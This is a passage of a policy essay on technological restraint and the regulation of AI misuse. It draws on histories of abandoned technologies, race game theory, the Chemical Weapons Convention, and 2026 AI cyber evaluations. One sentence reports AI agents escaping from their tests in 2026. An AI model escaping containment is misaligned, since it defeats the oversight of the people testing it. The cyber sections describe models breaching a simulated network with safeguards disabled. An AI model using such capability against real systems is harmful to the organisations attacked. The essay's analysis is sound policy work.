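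Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries. They could do this because Japan was at peace and hard to invade. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and modern cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised and built a modern army. Historians now think the Japanese kept many guns but stopped improving them, which fits Dafoe's account just as well. Research summarised by PoliSciData also supports him. It found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is more evenly spread between them.

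Dafoe's mechanism works best once somebody has the technology. Before that, governments react only to the fear that a rival will get it first. That fear can be mistaken, as it was when American scientists thought they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader claim in his technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It gives no dates, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years or a thousand.

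Inventors also often have the same idea independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions and discoveries. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such cases are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person, but weaker evidence that people can't prevent one, because hardly anyone was trying to prevent the telephone.

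In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, surveyed about a thousand years of bans on technology and concluded that they usually only delay its adoption. In one of his examples, scribes delayed the arrival of printing in Paris by just 20 years. But his survey leaves out technologies that people dropped before anyone needed to ban them.

### Technologies that people gave up

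Matthijs Maas, who collected the metaphors for AI, also lists cases of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). In these cases, people decided not to develop or deploy a technology that someone had reason to want. His list also includes long delays that nobody intended. The table groups some of the listed cases by main cause.

| Main cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| Concern about risks, or treaty commitments | American plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and some space-based missile defences |
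| Risk and cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
| Government policy | Japan's restrictions on firearms |
| Conflicts within government | French hovertrains; delays to India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's long-range missiles |
| Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Culture | Early electric cars, which American buyers came to see as less masculine than petrol cars |
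| Earlier investment in other methods | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, which may have lost decades this way |

Nuclear weapons provide the most examples of deliberate decisions not to develop a technology. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Sweden, for example, did about two decades of research that could have led to a bomb, and gave up the idea in the 1960s. These countries had a strong military motive, and several had the skills. But other countries did build the bomb, so these cases are evidence only that individual countries can do without a technology.

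In some of the other cases, stopping meant giving up less. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust to make an area uninhabitable. The material was dangerous to handle and became less radioactive over time, and atomic bombs were more useful.

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to try to wash out enemy supply routes with extra rain. Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes, but the flights stopped five years before governments signed the treaty against using the weather as a weapon. The treaty may have discouraged anyone from trying again. It is also unclear how much extra rain the flights produced, so the Americans may not have given up much.

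### Three technologies worth billions

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of them for the group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

Geoengineering is a test of a prediction by von Neumann. He expected people to control the climate within a few decades, and wrote that once such possibilities became real, "they will be exploited". He had noticed that dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa reflected sunlight away from the Earth. The most discussed form of geoengineering would copy this effect by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. It might also shift rainfall or damage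 the ozone layer, although he thinks these risks are much smaller than those of climate change.

No country has tried geoengineering. Until 2006 scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, and environmental groups helped to stop both of the outdoor experiments that researchers had proposed since 2010. Governments won't use a method that nobody has tested, so stopping the tests has also kept geoengineering from being used.

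The taboo on solar geoengineering is weakening. In April 2022 the startup Make Sunsets began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 another startup, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own particles.

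AI Impacts considers a scenario in which looser regulation had let the United States generate a fifth of its electricity from cheaper nuclear power instead of coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour on a fifth of that would come to $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. If the reactors replaced natural gas, which has already displaced much of the coal, they would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

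The reasons for stopping reactors varied by country. In the United States, local protesters blocked individual projects, and regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. High interest rates and slower growth in demand also led companies to cancel orders. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. France had no such reversal. Its government launched a huge programme in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity.

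The restraint on nuclear power may not last either. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* criticizes the industry's current revival for almost exclusively serving AI's demand for power.

The remaining case is a research method, the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought forward Covid-19 vaccines by two months. It takes the pandemic's total cost to the United States to be $10–22 trillion. If that cost and the deaths are spread evenly over 25 months, two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. A comparison of deaths before and after vaccination suggests that only about 20,000 lives would have been saved.

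Ethics committees had little reason to hurry. People will blame a committee for approving a trial in which a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster trial might have prevented. It is unclear how much time challenge trials would have saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated a possible saving of one to eight months, while *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that there might have been none. Ordinary trials still produced several vaccines within a year, so the committees' caution may have delayed the vaccines but did not prevent them.

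In all three cases, it is unclear who could have collected the benefits. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year. An electricity company earns no revenue from the lives saved by cleaner air. An AI company, by contrast, can charge its customers for much of the value it creates.

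### Replacing CFCs

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a plausible case that nobody there has investigated. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required them to halve the use of the main CFCs. They soon strengthened it to require a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

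Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. Every country eventually joined.

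Some producers cheated. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China using air measurements from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities then cracked down, and emissions fell. Because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released, a few years of cheating delayed its recovery only slightly.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest evidence that governments can end the use of a profitable technology almost everywhere. But people kept their refrigerators, so we can't learn from it whether governments could have persuaded them to give up refrigeration.

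### How far to trust these histories

Any list of abandoned technologies is probably too short, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. Historians write about weapons that armies used, but seldom about a proposal that an official turned down in a memo. Maas adds that people looking back tend to assume that a technology nobody built could never have worked.

However, some of the abandoned technologies may not have worked. Project Excalibur, one of the missile defences on his list, would have used a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers, and years of tests failed to show that it was practical. A fair test of restraint is whether those who gave up a technology believed at the time that it would work and benefit them. Sweden's nuclear weapons programme meets this test fairly well, but radiological weapons mostly do not.

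We also can't use these lists to estimate how often restraint succeeds. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then choose the promising ones. That is a reasonable way to show that restraint is possible, but estimating its success rate would require a sample of dangerous and valuable technologies that included the ones people went on to build.

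Many of the cases also involve a technology being delayed rather than stopped. Even under the plan that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present for the United States and China to slow AI down, only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

A delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. Dafoe points out that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but hard to apply, because someone has to find two workable paths and predict where each will lead. For AI, preparing would include finding better ways to control and monitor models, which researchers are already working on.

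### Conditions that favoured restraint

These histories suggest several conditions that make restraint easier. AI meets some of them only in part, and clearly fails the one about profits.

**Revenue during development.** Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing in the meantime. But developers can sell each generation of AI models while they work on the next. In 2023 AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. By 2026 investment in AI data centres alone was more than four times that.

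**Few developers.** AI meets this condition fairly well, at least for the most capable models. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread, because others can copy it once it exists. If the leading developers stopped, those behind them would have less to copy. But several Chinese developers are only months behind, so they would soon have to stop too for the halt to hold.

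**Visibility.** A nuclear reactor under construction is easy to recognise. A large data centre is just as easy to see, but AI Impacts notes that outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

**Public aversion.** In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. By early 2025, opponents had blocked or delayed about $64 billion of American data-centre projects, according to the research project Data Center Watch. The campaign against nuclear power also began with local protests. But people who dislike AI often use it anyway, and many of a data centre's opponents object to its noise or its use of water and electricity, so they might accept it elsewhere.

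**An alarming accident.** Chernobyl and Fukushima turned Italian and German voters against nuclear power, but neither accident led France to abandon it. The AI agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 caused much less public alarm than a reactor accident, though OpenAI put a large training run on hold. A worse AI accident might lead to stronger controls, but relying on one would be terrible, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

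Specialised AI can substitute for general-purpose models in some tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot send emails or write malware. No specialised system can replace an agent that can do most office work, because customers are paying for its generality.

### Is one defector enough?

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in Wired that protection against the most dangerous new technologies, including intelligent machines, would not work. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting their development. The usual reply is that relinquishment fails if even one capable country or company refuses to take part.

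Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argued more modestly in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that there are many options between full speed and a permanent ban. For example, researchers can refuse to work on dangerous projects, and companies can delay them. She also questioned whether AI is an arms race, since winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built.

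An example shows why beliefs about the risk matter. Suppose two countries can each build a very powerful AI or stop. A country scores 100 if it builds the AI first without causing a catastrophe, 40 if its rival does, 60 if neither builds, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever builds. The table gives a country's average score.

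| Risk of catastrophe | Both build | It builds alone | Rival builds alone | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 90 | 36 | 60 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 75 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 20 | 60 |

At a 10% risk, both countries prefer the race to stopping together. At 25% they would both do better by stopping, but each could gain by cheating, so they need a way to check on each other. At 50% neither gains by cheating, and each only needs to be confident that the other will stop.

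The reply about defectors is right that if the rival is certain to build, a country does better by building too, whatever the risk. But as Grace argues, the rival's decision depends on how large it believes the risk is. A government that thinks the risk is 10% will want to keep going even if its rival thinks it is 50%, so evidence that convinces both governments that the risk is high could do more to restrain them than a promise.

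The amount of harm a defector could do also matters. He Jiankui and Make Sunsets broke taboos without causing a global disaster. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even controls as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough. For now, most lone defectors could not get enough chips to build a leading model, but that barrier is weakening.

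For this reason Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause in AI would probably need a worldwide police state. Heninger replies that ordinary regulation has held back whole industries for about 50 years while the rest of the economy kept growing. In the United States, no reactor on which construction began after 1978 started up until 2023, and this didn't require a world government. He adds that when regulation drives innovation out of one country, it often doesn't move to another, because innovation depends on skilled people, capital and stable laws, which are hard to find together. He admits that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research.

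Barnett accepts that gradually tightening rules within existing institutions might achieve a 50-year pause, but thinks a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Heninger doubts that even a police state could last that long unless each generation persuaded the next to maintain it.

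## When does misuse outweigh benign use?

A government that doesn't want to stop AI development can still ban particular kinds of AI or limit who may use them. People often defend such measures by arguing that a technology does more harm through misuse than good through benign use. This is the right comparison for a complete ban, which gives up all the benefits to prevent all the harm. A milder restriction should be judged by comparing the harm it would prevent with the benefits it would remove.

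### How much harm justifies a restriction

Suppose that benign use of an AI system is worth $10 billion a year. A complete ban is worthwhile only if misuse does more than $10 billion of harm a year. Now suppose the developer could check its customers' identities, which would prevent 80% of the misuse but also 5% of the benign use, because some honest customers would give up. The checks would cost $500 million a year in lost benefits, so they are worthwhile once the expected harm from misuse exceeds $625 million, 80% of which is $500 million. An AI company could therefore be wrong to oppose the checks even if its product does far more good than harm.

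The table gives the benefits minus the harm, in billions of dollars a year.

| Harm from unrestricted misuse | No restriction | Identity checks | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 20 | −10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 60 | −50 | −2.5 | 0 |

Even if misuse would do $20 billion of harm, twice the benefit of benign use, the checks are still much better than a ban. A ban would prevent the last fifth of the harm but give up the remaining $9.5 billion of benefits, so it would be better than the checks only if unrestricted misuse would do more than $47.5 billion of harm. Even when total harm exceeds total benefit, a ban is the best choice only if nobody can find a restriction that separates misuse from benign use fairly well.

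These figures assume that people who fail the checks cannot use another model. If three quarters of the misusers whom the checks stop can switch to an open-weight model, misuse falls by only 20% and the threshold rises to $2.5 billion. Enforcement is also a burden. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear non-proliferation has required, among other things, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

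### A small chance of a disaster

Suppose that ordinary misuse of the same system, mostly fraud, does $300 million of harm a year, which is too little to justify the checks. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage would add $1 billion a year to the expected harm, making the checks clearly worthwhile. If the chance were one in 10,000, the attack would add only $100 million a year, and the checks would not be worthwhile.

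The decision therefore depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure. Experience won't reveal it soon, because even if the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without one. Anyone who wants a restriction can also justify it by imagining a bigger disaster, so it is reasonable to ask how the disaster would happen and why the restriction would prevent it.

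The checks may be much worse at preventing the attack than the fraud, since a determined terrorist will try harder than a petty criminal to get around them. If they prevent 80% of the fraud but reduce the risk of the attack by only 20%, they save $240 million plus $200 million, or $440 million in total, which is less than the $500 million they cost.

### Restricting what AI can do

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capabilities, uses them, and harms people, and then others respond. Governments can intervene at any stage, but they usually wait until somebody commits or attempts a crime, because by then they know more about the person's intent. A developer deciding what a model may do often lacks this information, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the fraudulent emails.

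Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on capabilities as a blunt tool, worth considering when later measures don't work well enough, the harm is large, and the restriction does little damage to benign use. They give nuclear weapons as an example of later measures failing, because defending against a nuclear attack is so difficult.

They weigh a restriction by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the harm from all misuse divided by the value of all benign use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how well the restriction identifies and reduces misuse with how much benign use it catches and reduces by mistake. In the identity-check example, the break-even point of $625 million gives a Value Ratio of 0.0625, and removing 80% of misuse and 5% of benign use gives a Targetedness Ratio of 16. Their product is 1, and the restriction is worthwhile when the product is above 1.

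The Targetedness Ratio is often low in practice. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter with those rates would have a ratio of about 2.9, so it would be worth using only if misuse did more than a third as much harm as benign use did good.

Drug discovery is a better case for restriction. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery system to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. They did it to warn people and made none of the molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers keep such systems on their own servers, block highly toxic results, keep records, and give approved access to scientists who work on antidotes. Few researchers looking for medicines need a list of poisons, so these limits would hinder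 little useful work.

However, the researchers built their system from public data and software, so someone else could do the same. The molecules it lists can't hurt anyone until somebody makes them, and Anderljung and Hazell think it is probably more important to require custom chemical manufacturers to check what their customers order.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) concerns technologies for which no ordinary restriction would be enough. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones bring both benefit and harm, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials, but when physicists began working on them, nobody knew that they couldn't be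 made in a kitchen.

Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no institution can solve the hardest problems of global cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause devastation even at great harm to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

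| Type of vulnerability | What would cause the devastation | Bostrom's imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home |
| Type 2a | Powerful states have the means and a reason to cause it | A country can destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons if it strikes first |
| Type 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Greenhouse gases warm the planet far more than they really do |
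| Type 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, which people set off by accident | A physics experiment destroys the Earth |

A model that helped a lone terrorist make a contagious pathogen would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Loss of control over an AI system is closer to Type 0, because nobody intends it.

The hypothesis is hard to test. Even if people had drawn 1,000 comparable inventions without a black ball, the chance of drawing one each time could still be as high as about 0.3%. Whether an invention is a black ball also depends on what else people have invented. A new pathogen might devastate a world without vaccines but do much less damage where factories can make a vaccine within weeks.

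Bostrom's possible remedies for Type 1 include extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He recognises that a government could use this for oppression, and says a vulnerable world might need it, but doesn't recommend building it now. Surveillance on this scale should go through the same calculation as any other technology. Even a small chance that it would bring permanent tyranny could outweigh the risk it was meant to remove.

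### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans toxic chemicals only when people make or keep them for a forbidden purpose. It permits their use in industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, as long as the types and quantities fit the purpose. Waterworks, for example, can freely buy chlorine to disinfect drinking water, even though armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers newly invented poisons that aren't on any list.

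The treaty adds stricter rules for chemicals with fewer peaceful uses. Sarin has almost none, so a country may keep no more than one tonne in total of sarin and similar chemicals, for research, medicine or protection. Phosgene was used as a weapon in the First World War, but factories now use large amounts of it to make plastics. The treaty allows this if their governments declare large-scale production and accept inspections.

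This system has not stopped every government from using chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. But the system shows how a treaty can ban a weapon without shutting down an industry that uses the same chemicals.

An AI law that took the same approach would leave general-purpose models legal, forbid people to use them for purposes such as making weapons, and tightly restrict the few specialised tools with little peaceful use. Inspectors would find it harder to detect misuse, though. A factory that holds far more of a chemical than its products need looks suspicious, but a question about toxins looks much the same whether a doctor or a poisoner types it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected with the convention mostly restrict access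 to chemicals and their ingredients, and focus less on information about them.

### Technologies with few good uses

Some people argue that certain AI systems have so few good uses that governments should treat them like the most dangerous chemicals. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, calls for control of facial recognition "on par with nuclear waste". He argues that the technology reduces faces to patterns in ways that create and reinforce discredited ideas about race and gender, and that this flaw cannot be fixed. He also thinks that its risks, like plutonium's, vastly outweigh its benefits.

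The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) reports that some people see legitimate police uses for facial recognition, such as finding a missing child, and want it regulated but not banned. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other city agencies from using the technology.

Stark's comparison fits some uses of facial recognition better than others. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored record, and the owner can choose a password instead. A police camera may compare everyone in a crowd with a list of suspects. If it scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the list, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag about 100 innocent people and at most ten suspects. Better software would reduce these mistakes but also make the camera more useful to a government that wanted to identify protesters.

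Stark notes that even plutonium has a few permitted uses, such as powering space probes. The European Union's AI Act similarly forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places in general, but lets countries make exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Allowing these exceptions seems better than a complete ban if courts keep them narrow. Plutonium is a less helpful guide to enforcement, because facial recognition is software that anyone can copy.

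"Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, are an easier case. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early one, DeepNude, as a capability that people should prefer did not exist. If a restriction makes such an app worthless, they consider that "a blessing, not a curse". The benefits are so small that even modest harm would justify a ban, and the harm to the main victims, women and girls, is serious.

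A European ban on AI systems that generate abusive sexual material took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, this material includes child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies can't sell systems intended to make such material, or systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. A company can therefore keep selling a general image generator if it adds adequate safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

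Enforcing the ban is harder than justifying it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is far too short to judge a law, and regulators can also press the companies that lead people to the apps. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the European Commission said it had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. But someone who has downloaded an image model can still misuse it at home, so the ban will probably make such images rarer without ending them.

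### Attackers and defenders

In the calculations so far, the harm from misuse is a fixed amount, but it depends on how well people can defend themselves. A technology that helps attackers may help defenders as much or more.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more in a conflict, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. According to War on the Rocks, this happens with software because when both sides start to find more flaws, attackers discover some that the defenders have missed, but eventually the defenders will have found and fixed them all.

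Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If each side finds 10%, attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. At 50% they have 25, at 90% they have 9 again, and at 99% they have about one. An AI model that raises both sides from 10% to 50% therefore makes the program less safe, while a later model that raises them from 50% to 99% makes it safer. In reality, one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker, and programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Defenders also have to install repairs for the flaws they find.

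A related problem is whether to publish a discovery that both attackers and defenders could use. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the answer depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix and send it out over the internet, and criminals may already know about the flaw.

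Biology can be different from software. If scientists published a way to make a virus more contagious, nobody could protect people with a quick update. Developing a vaccine might take months or years, and few terrorists would have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply adopting the habits of software security. Whether AI is more like software or biology probably depends on the discovery and on whether the developer can still update the model.

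Some people doubt that new technology changes the balance between attack and defence much, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* mainly objects that deaths don't measure this balance. For example, nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but the fear of using them may have prevented wars.

### Cyberattacks in 2026

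Computer security is the best test of these ideas because AI models became very good at it in 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April so that defenders could find flaws before attackers had an equivalent model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

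The head start seems to have been shorter than seven months. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that a rival was close behind. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had thus stopped limiting who could use such a model and begun restricting its uses instead.

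In October AI helped security researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that their audits used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks. This is encouraging for disclosure, although website owners probably acted faster than usual because the flaws were in the news.

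British officials are more worried about organisations that don't act. In September, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker who makes a mistake can try again, while a hospital that lets an AI agent change its systems might shut down something patients need.

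Software companies were meanwhile repairing flaws at record rates. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) cites more than a thousand repairs in one month to Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. Nearly all of the attacks the agency had seen were preventable with standard precautions. They were also easy to detect, although future tools might be stealthier. The two announcements are compatible if some criminals had switched to AI without attacking more often,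 or if the agency noticed the rise only after a delay.

Either way, these victims have not reached Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, in which defenders have the advantage. The weaknesses were already known and the organisations hadn't dealt with them, so finding flaws was no longer their main problem.

In December AISI published results for a much harder target, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. The network followed many of the best security practices and had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

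The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions should be less dangerous. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These are important limits, especially since the NCSC finds current AI attacks easy to notice. But open models without safeguards may reach the same level within months.

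Defenders can also afford $168. A company could pay a trusted tester to run the same kind of model against its own network, then fix the flaws it found. Large companies with security staff will probably benefit. A small clinic that can't install ordinary updates on time won't, however good the model is, so AI could make the internet safer for some organisations and more dangerous for others.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

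Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that restrictions should buy time for defenders. She is replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to threaten rivals' AI projects and also to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

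Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to cause a catastrophe, but doubts that anyone can keep dangerous AI from them indefinitely. She distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and restricting a fixed level of ability. Building the most advanced model at any given time takes an enormous number of chips, so governments can track who is building it. But once a model can help a novice to attack a power grid, the cost of building another that can do the same falls quickly. Within a couple of years it may run on a good laptop.

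She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept falling. Governments would begin by watching enrichment plants, and eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

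Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use this time to help power companies improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stockpile protective equipment and to prepare to make vaccines faster. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new models private for a time, and better forecasts that let defenders start earlier.

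How much a delay is worth depends heavily on whether defenders use it to prepare. Suppose a new capability would do $1 billion of harm a month until defenders adapt, which takes six months, and $200 million a month afterwards. If a restriction delays the spread by three months and defenders start work immediately, it prevents $3 billion of harm. If they wait until the capability has spread, the same restriction prevents only $600 million, because six months of the higher harm still follow.

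The events of 2026 mostly support Toner's argument. Restricting Mythos Preview gave selected organisations a few months at most, which was enough to repair some widely used software. But many of the organisations that criminals attacked that autumn had neglected precautions they could have taken years earlier. A longer delay would not have helped them much without money, staff or rules that made them act.

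Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances too fast or defences are too hard to build. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is less confident that people could adapt to a loss of control, because they have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.
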